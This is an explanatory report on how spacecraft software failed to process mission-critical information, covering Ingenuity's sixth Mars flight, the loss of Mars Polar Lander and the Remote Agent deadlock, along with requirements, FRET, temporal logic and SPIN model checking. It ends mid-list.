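# How Spacecraft AI Can Fail to Process Mission-Critical Information, and How Such Failures Are Specified, Tested and Answered For

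## What a mission-critical information processing failure is

A spacecraft far from Earth depends on software that makes decisions without waiting for a person. The software reads the sensors, works out where the craft is and what condition it is in, and chooses what to do next. Mission-critical information is any data or instruction that can end the mission if the software loses it, misreads it or uses it too late. An information processing failure happens when the craft has such information, or should have it, but the information does not lead to the right decision in time. Such a failure can end a mission even when all the hardware works. This report uses "spacecraft AI" broadly to mean any software, on board or on the ground, that makes decisions people would otherwise make. Some of it learns from data, but much of it is conventional code.

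### The sixth flight of Ingenuity

Ingenuity was a 1.8 kg helicopter that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built and sent to Mars with the Perseverance rover. On its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, it was to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second, fly 15 metres south while taking pictures, then fly 50 metres northeast and land. Near the end of the 150-metre leg, it began to speed up, slow down and rock back and forth. It kept rocking for the rest of the flight, tilting more than 20 degrees at times, and its power use spiked. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, explained what went wrong in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

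The explanation starts with how the helicopter kept track of its own motion. Mars has no satellite navigation and no strong magnetic field to steer by. Ingenuity carried an inertial measurement unit, a small sensor for acceleration and rotation, and its software added up the readings over time to get position, speed and attitude (which way the craft points and how far it tilts). This running figure is the state estimate. Sensor errors add up along with everything else, so the estimate drifts. A camera pointing straight down took 30 pictures a second to correct it, and for each picture the software went through the same steps:

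1. It read the picture's time stamp to establish when the camera had taken it.
2. It predicted where certain rocks and sand ripples, familiar from earlier pictures, should appear at that moment.
3. It found where they did appear.
4. It used the difference to correct the state estimate.

Grip, Lam and colleagues, in *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter*, a design paper from before the launch, describe the method as an extended Kalman filter, a standard way to blend a prediction with a measurement. In outline:

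new estimate = old estimate + K × (measured position of the features − predicted position)

Here K is a weight that depends on how much the software can trust the measurement relative to the prediction. The formula works only if both positions in the bracket are for the same instant.

About 54 seconds into the flight, the image pipeline dropped one picture. That alone would probably have done little harm, since the next picture was due a thirtieth of a second later. But every picture after that reached the navigation software with the wrong time stamp. If the stamp was off by one frame, a helicopter flying at 4 metres per second would have moved about 13 centimetres in that time. When the software matched a wrongly stamped picture against an earlier, correctly stamped one, its position estimate would therefore be off by 13 centimetres. The control system would then tilt the craft to correct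 an error that did not exist. Tilting also moves the camera's view (at a height of 10 metres, one degree shifts it by about 17 centimetres on the ground), so with the timing wrong, each correction would produce new false errors. This example is simplified and the one-frame offset is assumed, but it fits Grip's account of constant corrections for phantom errors.

Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. Grip credits a generous stability margin, since the designers had built the controller to tolerate large errors, including errors in timing. The rotors, motors and batteries also coped with the extra demands. Below a height of about 1 metre, the software stopped using the camera, so the false corrections stopped and the craft levelled out before touchdown, when the landing gear required a tilt of no more than 15 degrees. According to Grip and colleagues, the designers stopped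 using the camera at that height because dust from the rotors might mislead the sensors and a sudden jump in the estimate might make the software detect a touchdown too early, not to guard against bad time stamps.

The helicopter had an automatic response to navigation trouble. If 50 packets in a row from the navigation computer failed to arrive (a tenth of a second at 500 packets a second), a separate flight computer would switch to a simpler estimate and land at once. On the sixth flight the helicopter continued to its planned landing area, so this response evidently did not trigger. The rule covered missing data, but the navigation computer was still sending data that were wrong.

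A month later, in NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps*, operations lead Teddy Tzanetos gave the team's hypothesis for why the pipeline dropped a picture. Taking 13-megapixel colour photographs put a heavy load on the processor, which in rare cases could make it drop a navigation picture. The team took no colour photographs on flights seven and eight, and planned a software update to detect and correct out-of-sync time stamps. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation. It uses a formal model of the helicopter's data flow to show that if one picture took unusually long to process, the next could overtake it, and the software might then discard the late one. The model rests on the researchers' assumptions about code they had not seen, and it explains the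 lost picture but not the wrong time stamps that followed, which caused the failure. NASA's hypothesis seems better supported, though Tzanetos did not present it as proven.

A written requirement could have ruled out the failure, such as "The navigation software shall detect any picture whose time stamp disagrees with the camera's frame count, and shall correct or discard it." The matching test is to deliberately drop a frame in a simulated flight and check the effect on the navigation estimate. Before launch, JPL ran 247 simulated flights with random changes in wind, terrain, sensor errors and computer delays, and the craft touched down within its limits in all of them. Grip and colleagues list delays among these changes, but no lasting mismatch between pictures and their time stamps.

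### From sensor to report

Ingenuity's software had no trained network, but information passed through it in the same steps as in nearly all spacecraft AI. The first step is sensing, which Ingenuity did with a camera, an inertial unit and a laser that measured height. The software then computes a state estimate from the readings. It makes a decision, such as to fly to the next waypoint or to land, and turns this into a command to the motors. The last step is the report to Earth, which Ingenuity sent through the rover.

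*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the main professional society in the field, divides the work in much the same way. Sensing and perception, which include state estimation, come first, followed by reasoning and acting. The paper adds that an autonomous system must be able to judge how accurate its own information is. On the sixth flight, the software accepted each time stamp without judging its accuracy.

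Information can fail at any point on this path, and in different ways. Ingenuity's career supplies examples of most of them.

- Lost: the information never arrives, like the picture that dropped out at 54 seconds.
- Wrongly rejected: a true reading arrives and the software throws it out as implausible. Ingenuity's software discarded ground features that did not fit a flat surface. This usually removed bad matches, but it could also remove a correct sighting of the top of a boulder.
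- Wrongly accepted: a false reading passes as true. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, gave a hypothetical example in a 2018 policy paper. A weather instrument in orbit loses its calibration, its data look normal taken by themselves, and a forecasting system uses them and misses a severe storm. A comparison with other instruments would have exposed the error.
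- Misinterpreted: the reading is true and the software draws the wrong conclusion from it. As NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* explains, the engineers had built the navigation on the assumption that the ground is flat. Over a crater, features at different heights cross the picture at different speeds, and the software put this down to the helicopter's own movement. The estimated heading could then be wrong.
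- Stale or late: the content is right but belongs to another moment, or comes too late to use.
- Correct but not acted on: one part of the system detects the problem and nothing follows. The Aerospace Corporation describes how an anomaly found in one component may never reach the others, which go on processing bad data.
- Not reported: people on Earth do not learn what happened in time to help. After Ingenuity's last flight, in January 2024, it took six days for pictures of the broken rotor blades to arrive, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), although there the cause of the silence was a power drain and not a software fault.

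One accident can involve several of these failures. On the sixth flight, the software lost a picture, attached the wrong times to the later ones, and then accepted them. Asking where a check could have stopped the sequence is usually more useful than arguing over which label fits best.

### Why the craft has to decide alone

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so they take about 1.3 seconds to cover the roughly 384,000 km to the Moon. At least 2.6 seconds therefore pass between an event there and the arrival of a response from a controller on Earth. That delay is tolerable for a slow rover but not for the last seconds of a landing. For Mars, Roumage and colleagues give a delay of at least 5 minutes. When the two planets are farthest apart, at around 400 million km, the one-way delay is about 22 minutes.

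Ingenuity's controller adjusted the rotors 500 times a second, a rate of 150,000 every 5 minutes. The sixth flight was shorter than the ninth, which set a record at 2 minutes and 46 seconds, so the helicopter landed before any sign of trouble could have reached Earth. Limited bandwidth and short contact windows also restrict communication, according to a NASA (2021) article on testing autonomous guidance and navigation. When a decision is needed sooner than these limits allow, the craft must make it itself.

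The same article distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated system carries out a sequence planned in advance, while an autonomous one pursues a goal without outside control. Ingenuity had some of both. People on Earth chose the waypoints before each flight, and the helicopter kept itself in the air between them.

### Fault protection, requirements and tests

Since no one can step in, engineers give the craft fault protection, onboard software that detects faults and responds to them without waiting for Earth. Ingenuity's rule about 50 missing packets is an example. On many spacecraft, the usual response to a serious fault is safe mode, a minimal state in which the craft seeks power and contact with Earth and waits for help. An orbiter, for instance, might stop its observations, turn its solar panels to the Sun and listen for commands. But Grip and colleagues note that Ingenuity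 had no true safe mode, because it could stay up for only a minute or two and would tumble without constant control. Instead, it would land wherever it was. The ground there might be worse than the planned site, so the designers reserved this response for serious faults, such as a lasting loss of sensor data or a failed computer.

Fault protection can only be as good as the requirements it is built to meet. A requirement is a written statement of what a system shall do, precise enough for someone to check. "The helicopter shall touch down at a horizontal speed of no more than 0.5 metres per second" is one of Ingenuity's, slightly reworded. "The helicopter shall land gently" would be too vague to check. A statement with a number in it can also be too vague. The Aerospace Corporation writes that space systems often need assured performance of at least 99.999 percent, but a developer could not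 test against this without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it were a percentage of pictures from a camera like Ingenuity's, it would allow one failure about every 56 minutes of flight.

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements, as JPL did when it compared the 247 simulated landings with the limits on speed and tilt. Validation is checking whether a system that meets its requirements does what the mission needs. A navigation system may pass every test over flat, pebbly ground and still be unsuitable for a region of smooth sand ripples, where JPL believes a lack of visible features led to Ingenuity's final crash. NASA estimates that design takes about 20 percent of the time on a typical spacecraft, and that planning and carrying out verification and validation take the other 80 percent.

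### Four kinds of spacecraft AI

Planners and diagnosis engines use a model of the spacecraft written by engineers. A planner searches for a series of actions that would reach a given goal. A diagnosis engine compares the model's predictions with sensor readings and looks for the fault that best explains any difference.

Rule-based autonomy is simpler. Engineers write conditions and attach a response to each, as with the missing packets and the emergency landing. Much fault protection works this way, and many people would not call it AI. AIAA likewise treats AI as one of several ways to achieve autonomy, and adds that some AI systems only advise people and are not autonomous.

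A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers in a network until the network gives the right outputs for a collection of examples, such as pictures with the craters already marked. The trained network contains no rules that a person wrote for the task. Language models are very large networks trained mainly on text. They take instructions in ordinary language and can write plans or commands.

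The best-documented failures, including those of several landers and a lunar orbiter, come from conventional software, while trained networks and language models have a much shorter flight record. The older cases are still relevant to the newer systems because a network is part of the same path from sensor to report. If a trained network had done Ingenuity's navigation using the same wrong time stamps, training alone would not have protected it. Engineers can also require any of the four kinds to detect stale data, and can test this by supplying some.

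The comparison does not extend to the inside of the network. With the missing-packets rule, a reviewer can read the threshold, ask why it is 50, and test the software with 49 missing packets and then with 50. After the sixth flight, the team could trace the trouble to the handling of time stamps and plan a specific repair. A trained network has no written rule to inspect, and its developers may not know where its behaviour changes. They can retrain it on more examples, but they then have to retest it, because retraining may have changed its answers to other inputs. The Aerospace Corporation suggests periodically testing such systems on inputs whose correct answers are known. That would catch some errors but reveal little about how the network handles out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training or test data. A spacecraft visiting a place for the first time is likely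 to encounter some of these.

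## Mars Polar Lander, 1999: a requirement that did not reach the software

Ingenuity's designers appear to have had no rule for pictures with the wrong time stamp. Mars Polar Lander's engineers did write a rule against the danger that probably destroyed their craft, but the programmers' instructions omitted a vital clause.

Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the lander for JPL to study climate and ice near the south pole of Mars. On 3 December 1999 it turned to enter the atmosphere, lost contact with Earth as planned, and never regained it. The JPL Special Review Board, in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), concluded that the lander's conventional, rule-based software had probably shut down the landing engines about 40 metres above the ground.

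### A signal from 1,500 metres up

Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two "contact" readings in a row from any one leg as a landing. It was not supposed to act on these readings until the radar showed an altitude of 40 metres.

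The legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could switch on a leg's touchdown sensor for a few hundredths of a second. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software set its stored touchdown state to "true" and never reset it. The JPL Special Review Board reconstructed what would have happened next in that case.

| Time after entry | Altitude | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown state | Engine command |
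|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | Above 1,500 m | No contact | False | None |
| About 4 min 13 s | About 1,500 m | Contact, twice in a row | True | None, because the touchdown logic is not yet enabled |
| The next minute | Falling to 40 m | No contact | Still true | None |
| About 5 min 16 s | 40 m | No contact | Still true | Shut down |

The software had a safeguard. At 40 metres it checked each sensor's current readings and marked the sensor as failed if two in a row showed contact. By then the sensor had recovered, so it passed, but the shutdown decision used the stored state, which still showed contact. The safeguard therefore protected the lander from a sensor stuck in the "on" position, but the mission could still be lost if a sensor switched on briefly and recovered before the check.

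At 40 metres the lander was still falling at about 13 metres per second. Without engines, Martian gravity (about 3.7 metres per second squared) would have sped it up over the remaining distance:

impact speed = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second. One passage of the board's report gives the impact speed as about 20 metres per second, but others give 22, which agrees with the calculation.

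A false signal had to span two consecutive readings, which were 10 milliseconds apart, so any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was long enough. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never span two. For a duration of d milliseconds in between, the chance is (d − 10)/10 if the signal starts at a random time between readings, or one in five for a 12-millisecond signal. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, intended for launch in 2001, in a cold vacuum chamber. The signals from the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. In each test one leg's signal exceeded 20 milliseconds, which was enough even if the other two were too short.

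The board saw "little doubt about the probable cause" but did not claim proof. To save money, the project had decided not to send data to Earth during the descent, so no flight record exists. The board listed six other plausible causes, including a steep landing site, a loss of control as propellant shifted between the tanks, and a heatshield damaged by a micrometeoroid. The chamber tests are strong evidence that the software would have destroyed a working lander at 40 metres, but they cannot show that the lander was still working when it reached that height.

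### How the clause went missing

A system requirement describes what the whole spacecraft must do. Engineers divide it into requirements for each part, including a separate document for the software. Programmers write code to meet that document, and testers check the code against it, so a clause left out of the document is missing from both the design and the tests. The JPL Special Review Board set the system and software requirements for the touchdown sensors side by side (reworded here).

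| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry to keep the processor's load constant | Read the sensors 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | None |
| Test each sensor with two readings before using its data, and ignore any that seems to have failed | On enabling the touchdown logic, mark as bad any sensor that shows contact twice in a row |
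| Decide that the lander has touched down from two readings in a row by a single sensor | Generate the landing event from two readings in a row by any one good sensor |

The requirements called for reading the sensors early because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. As a result, the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded, and the instruction to disregard those readings was only in the missing clause. The clause was meant to protect against failed sensors and brief false signals, but even the system requirement gave no reason for it and mentioned neither problem.

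Some people on the project knew about the false signal. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown signs of it. Two weeks later, programmers and systems engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and nobody mentioned the signal. The board suspected that the mechanical engineers had not passed on their results in time. It also described the project as short of money, with many key areas depending on one person and much of the development staff working 60 hours a week.

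A test of the complete system could still have caught the fault. On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs of the actual lander with the touchdown code running. The software registered nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The sensors had been wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. The team rewired them and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software detected contact. But they did not unfold the legs again, so the only test that combined the jolt of the unfolding legs with the touchdown code was never run with working sensors. Another test, in which the software correctly ignored a simulated sensor stuck in the "on" position, may have falsely reassured the engineers.

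Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to its possible causes. It included a premature touchdown signal. According to the board, the team had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing. The fault came to light by accident, only after the loss, during a test on the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go when he noticed his mistake, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

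The lander's software contained another fault, which had little to do with a missing requirement. The software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived from Earth for a set time. But after landing, the timer would run only once the lander had received a command, so if the receiver failed during descent, the software would never switch to the backup. The board found that the requirements for this timer closely resembled those of other missions. Testing did not reveal the fault because every test sent commands after touchdown, which a lander with a dead receiver could not have received.

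### The height rule in FRET and in temporal logic

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. It translates each sentence into mathematical logic that other software can check. FRET did not exist in 1999, but the touchdown rule is a good way to show what it can do.

The rule in ordinary words might be "During descent, the touchdown software shall not shut down the engines while the lander is more than 40 metres above the surface." FRETISH divides this rule into fields.

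| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | During which part of the flight does the rule apply? | In descent mode |
| Condition | What event triggers it? | Left empty, so it applies throughout the scope |
| Component | Which part of the system must obey? | touchdown_monitor |
| Timing | When must the response hold? | Always |
| Response | What must be true? | If altitude > 40 then no engine_cutoff |

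The complete sentence, with "!" for "not", is:

`In descent mode the touchdown_monitor shall always satisfy if altitude > 40 then !engine_cutoff`

It would be a serious mistake to put the altitude in the condition field, as in "when altitude > 40 the touchdown_monitor shall always satisfy !engine_cutoff". According to NASA's slides on the tool, a condition triggers the response at the moment it becomes true. Combined with "always", this condition would forbid an engine shutdown from that moment until the end of the descent, including at touchdown.

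Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. It treats the descent as a series of steps, which can be 10 milliseconds each to match the sensor readings. An engineer could write the height rule as:

G ((D ∧ h > 40) → ¬C)

- G means "at every step".
- D means "the lander is in descent mode".
- h is the estimated altitude in metres.
- C means "the software commands an engine shutdown".
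- ∧ means "and", → means "if the left side is true, so is the right", and ¬ means "not".

The 1999 code satisfies this formula. Above 40 metres it stores the false signal but issues no command, so C is false at each of those steps. At 40 metres it shuts down the engines, and the formula does not restrict what happens there. The code can therefore pass even a flawless mathematical check against the formula and still destroy the lander.

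The original requirement called for collecting readings before entry and forbade only their "use". It did not specify whether keeping a result for later counted as use. One could argue that it did, and that the code therefore broke the requirement. Writing the formula does not settle the question, but it forces someone to ask it, because "use" has to become a variable that the software can observe.

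### Limiting the age of the evidence

A better rule states the evidence the software needs at shutdown: "During descent, the touchdown software shall shut down the engines only if a working sensor shows contact in its current and previous readings, both taken at or below 40 metres."

FRETISH has an operator for this, which NASA writes as persisted(n, p). For the touchdown rule, let persisted(1, p) mean that p is true now and was true one step earlier. For one leg, with "&" for "and", the sentence becomes:

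`In descent mode the touchdown_monitor shall always satisfy if engine_cutoff then (sensor_good & persisted(1, leg_contact & altitude <= 40))`

In temporal logic:

G ((D ∧ C) → (W ∧ E ∧ Y E))

W means the sensor has passed its health check, E means it shows contact and the altitude is 40 metres or less, and Y means "at the previous step". The other symbols are as before. For three legs, the formula has one copy of the part after the arrow for each leg, joined by "or". A single variable for "contact on any leg" would not work, because a reading from one leg followed by a reading from another would count as two in a row.

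The 1999 code breaks this rule at 40 metres, because C is true while E is false. Its evidence for shutdown was about 63 seconds old, while the limit under the new rule is 10 milliseconds.

Software that never shut down the engines would satisfy both rules, so the lander also needs one that requires it to act:

`In descent mode when (sensor_good & persisted(1, leg_contact & altitude <= 40)) the touchdown_monitor shall immediately satisfy engine_cutoff`

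Here the evidence belongs in the condition field, since its arrival should trigger the command. If a leg touches down just after a reading, the second contact reading comes almost 20 milliseconds after touchdown. That leaves about 30 of the permitted 50 milliseconds for the engines to stop.

FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some program could satisfy them all whatever the inputs. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, includes this check in its description of FRET. The check should catch the mistaken version of the height rule, because that version forbids a shutdown during the whole descent and the last rule requires one at touchdown. No program could obey both, provided the check treats the sensor's health as an input that the program cannot change.

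Test cases follow almost directly from the rules. Tracing each case by hand through the board's flow diagram shows what the 1999 code would have done.

| Test | Correct result | 1999 code |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor shows contact for 25 ms at 1,500 m, then recovers | Engines run until touchdown | Fails: shuts down at 40 m |
| A sensor sticks "on" when the legs unfold | Software ignores it and uses the other legs | Passes |
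| A sensor shows contact for a single reading at 20 m | Engines keep running | Passes |
| A sensor shows contact at the last reading above 40 m and the first below, then recovers | Engines keep running | Fails |
| No false signals, then a sensor shows contact on the ground | Shutdown at the second reading | Passes |

The false signal in the first test should last 25 milliseconds. At 12 milliseconds, the flawed code would pass about four times in five, so a tester who ran the test once would probably miss the flaw. The simulation also has to run without a break from the unfolding of the legs to the landing, because one that started at 40 metres would not have the false signal stored in memory.

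The fourth test is stricter than the repair engineers made for the 2001 lander. They added a line that resets the touchdown state to "false" on each pass, which fixes the fatal fault. Judging by the flow diagram, though, the repaired code would still combine one reading from just above 40 metres with one from just below. This breaks the rule, although the danger is tiny because the legs unfold a minute earlier.

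Blackburn, Busser and colleagues (2001), in *Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing*, showed that software can generate such tests. They modelled the touchdown requirements, and the tests their framework derived from the model exposed the fault. But they did this after the loss, when they already knew where to look.

### Formal requirements in practice

Most of the reported benefit of FRET comes from the discussions it prompts. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), researchers formalised 14 requirements for conventional aircraft engine control software. They met their industrial partner for an hour a month over ten months, and the partner's engineers reviewed each FRETISH version and cleared up ambiguities. That is a lot of time for 14 requirements, but the lander's engineers needed such a discussion about the word "use". In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*,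 Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) reviewed four of their own case studies and judged the tool suitable for drawing out requirements and tracing them into specifications. This is experienced users' opinion and does not show how many faults they would have missed without the tool.

Engineers can also use the formal rule to monitor an autonomous robot while it is running. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) uses another tool, Ogma, to turn FRET requirements into monitors for robots. One example requires a robot's current consumption to return to its limit within 10 seconds after high consumption has persisted in strong wind. Such a monitor needs only the values named in the rule, so it could check a trained network as easily as ordinary code. It is harder to specify what a network should guarantee, since its developers can seldom promise that it will always be right. FRETISH now has an optional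 probability field, so they could require, say, that a learned touchdown detector respond correctly in at least 99.9 percent of landings, but they would still have to find out whether it does.

FRET would not automatically have caught the clause that went missing from the lander's software document. Engineers can arrange requirements in the tool as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* points out that these links only organise the requirements and have no logical force. If a parent contains four clauses and its children cover only three, the tool can display them without a warning. Someone has to check separately that the children together guarantee the parent. An engineer who thought to do this could check small sets of rules with a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a model.

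Language models might reduce the work of writing formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) pursues direct translation from ordinary sentences to logic, to reduce the need for specialists. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that, in one of the researchers' own projects, translating into FRETISH first gave significantly more accurate results than going straight to temporal logic. The paper adds that safety-critical fields discourage or strictly regulate reliance on language models. The intermediate step also lets a sensor engineer who cannot read temporal logic read the requirement in FRETISH and object to it.

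The translation can also go wrong. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for FRET by rigorously defining what each sentence means, so that the generated formulas can be proved correct against that definition. A language model offers no such guarantee, and *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) lists ambiguity and verification among the remaining problems. Given the lander's original sentence, a model could easily return the height rule, which would be a faithful translation, but the code that probably destroyed the lander would satisfy it.

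### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Critics of formal requirements correctly object that such requirements cannot cover a hazard nobody has thought of. A proof can show that software obeys its rules, but not whether any rules are missing. This objection applies less well to Mars Polar Lander, because engineers had measured the false signal two years before the landing and the JPL experts had put a premature touchdown signal in their fault tree. No requirement or test passed this knowledge on to the people who needed it. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) accordingly calls for software requirements to include the known quirks of the hardware, such as brief false signals, and for tests to verify them.

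A well-chosen rule can also protect against causes that its author never imagined. The rule about the age of the evidence would block an early signal from electrical noise or an engineer pressing a button as well as one from the legs, because it specifies what counts as a landing instead of listing the ways a signal can be false. The engineer who pressed the button too early had accidentally given the software a bad input. For what no rule covers, the board recommended giving the software bad inputs deliberately to search for hidden flaws, a method called fault injection.

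The improved rule still has gaps. If engine vibration switched a sensor on for 20 milliseconds at a height of 30 metres, the rule would allow the shutdown, and the lander would fall. The rule also relies on the altitude estimate, which was badly wrong on later landers. If the estimate were 30 metres at a true height of 1,500 metres, the software could register the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing without violating any rule.

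## Remote Agent, 1999: a timing fault that testing missed

A single well-chosen test could have exposed the fault in Mars Polar Lander's software. The fault in Remote Agent, an AI system NASA flew earlier in 1999, was harder to find because it appeared only when two parts of the program ran in a particular order. A program with this kind of fault can pass a test thousands of times and then fail it with the same inputs.

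NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the Remote Agent experiment as the first operational use of AI in space flight. The system's three parts worked from hand-written models of the spacecraft. It contained no trained neural network and could not learn.

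### The planner, the executive and Livingstone

Operators usually send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. NASA's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), explains how the software turned goals into commands.

The planner's model set constraints on each activity. A plan to run the ion engine, for example, had to reserve 2,416 watts, keep the craft pointing in one direction, and put the engine on standby immediately before and after. Producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on a 20 MHz processor that the planner shared with the rest of the flight software.

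The executive carried out the plan. It split activities such as taking navigation pictures into individual commands, and checked that the necessary conditions, such as power to the camera, continued to hold. Because several activities ran at once, it used many threads, which are sequences of instructions that run alongside one another. A program called the scheduler controls which thread has the processor at any moment.

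Livingstone was the diagnosis engine. If the executive commanded a switch to turn off but the sensor still showed a current of 0.3 amps, either the switch was still on or the sensor was faulty. Livingstone looked for the most likely combination of component states that fitted all the readings, then for the least demanding action that would solve the problem, such as repeating the command.

The team tested all three parts on 17 May 1999 by giving Remote Agent false readings that made the camera's power switch seem stuck on. Repeated attempts to turn the camera off failed. The executive then dropped its plan and put the craft on standby, and the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on.

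### A signal between the check and the wait

Two of the executive's threads took turns, each waiting for an event from the other, doing its work, and signalling an event in return. A waiting thread does not run until a signal wakes it, and a signal sent before the thread starts waiting has no effect.

An event could therefore go unnoticed if it came while a thread was still busy. To prevent this, each event had a counter that went up by one at every signal. Before waiting, a thread compared the counter with the value it had last stored. If the counter had gone up, the thread resumed work without waiting.

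The sequence below follows the code that Havelund and colleagues published, but the counter values here are invented. Thread A waits for event 1 and signals event 2, while thread B does the reverse.

| Step | What happens | Event 1 counter | A's stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stores the counter's value and signals event 2, which wakes B | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | A compares the two numbers, finds them equal and is about to wait | 5 | 5 |
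| 3 | The scheduler switches to B before A starts waiting | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | B signals event 1, but no thread is waiting for it yet | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | B finds no new event 2 and starts waiting for one | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | The scheduler switches back to A, which starts waiting for event 1 | 6 | 5 |

A is now waiting for a signal that B has already sent, and B is waiting for a signal that A can send only after it wakes. This is a deadlock, in which neither thread can continue because each is waiting for the other. The cause is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the threads act. A missed B's signal only because it came between A's check and A's wait. If B had signalled before step 2, A would have found a higher number and skipped the wait, and if B had signalled after step 6, the signal would have woken A.

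No information was lost or false here. The counter correctly stood at 6, but A would not read it again until something woke it.

The repair is to put the check and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch threads. A suitable requirement would be "If an event occurs after a thread's last check, the thread shall process it without needing a further event." To test this, an engineer can force a pause between the check and the wait and send the event during the pause.

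### The ion engine stayed on

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May for an experiment planned to last two days. At about 7:00 the next morning, operators realised that it had not turned off the ion engine as expected. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) reports that the plan had stopped advancing, although the telemetry (the data sent to Earth) showed a healthy spacecraft and an otherwise healthy Remote Agent. Livingstone could not diagnose this fault because it had models of switches, sensors and thrusters but not of the executive's own threads.

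The operators used the executive's low-level commands to collect more data and then stopped the experiment. The craft was in no apparent danger, and a single command from Earth or from its fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely. By late afternoon, the engineers had found the missing critical section. Bernard and colleagues credit the detailed telemetry, which showed the engineers that the program was still running but had stopped executing its plan. The trade journalist John McHale wrote instead that the software's ability to diagnose and fix its own problems had proved useful.

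The experiment had met about 70 percent of its objectives by then. The team designed a six-hour scenario to cover the rest and tested it overnight, in about 10 hours. The scenario ran on Friday, 21 May, with three more simulated failures. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed stuck.

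A different failure occurred during this second run. As the ion engine was starting up, a message about its state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of that state became wrong. The error did no harm, and Bernard and colleagues had not found out why the message was lost when they wrote their report. They note that resending state values periodically would have avoided the problem. They had known about this weakness but considered the remedy outside the scope of the experiment. A test could have deleted one message during engine start-up and checked whether the estimate recovered.

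The team counted 100 percent of its objectives as met after the second run. Each objective was to demonstrate an ability, such as producing a plan on board or replanning after a failure, so one success was enough. None of the objectives included a failure rate.

### How SPIN finds the deadlock

In an ordinary test, the tester sees only the order of events that the scheduler picks, while a model checker tries every possible order. SPIN, a model checker that originated at Bell Labs, needs a model of the program and a property that the model should have.

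A minimal model of the deadlock tracks each thread's position (checking the counter, about to wait, waiting or signalling) and whether its event has occurred since the thread last stored the counter's value. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 states for each thread and at most 8 × 8 = 64 for the pair. SPIN starts from the initial state and follows every step that either thread could take next, then repeats this from each new state until there are no new ones.

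The property here is that the threads never reach a state in which neither can continue. SPIN checks for such states by default, and *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) explains that it reports them as "invalid end states". SPIN also prints a counterexample listing the steps from the initial state to the failure, much like the table above. If the engineer then combines the check and the wait into a single step, the position "about to wait" no longer exists, and SPIN finds no deadlock.

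Engineers can also state properties in temporal logic, as with the lander's height rule. SPIN turns the property's negation into a small machine that recognises forbidden sequences of events. It then looks for a run of the model that this machine would accept, according to *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Any such run is a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds for every run of the model.

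### The same error in 1997 and 1999

Two years before the flight, in April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues used SPIN on the part of the executive that prevents tasks from interfering with one another. A task that needs the camera on first locks this condition in a table, so that no other task can turn the camera off. If the camera loses power anyway, a thread called the daemon should detect the mismatch between the table and a database of the craft's actual state, and interrupt any task that depends on the camera. The researchers checked two properties:

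- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
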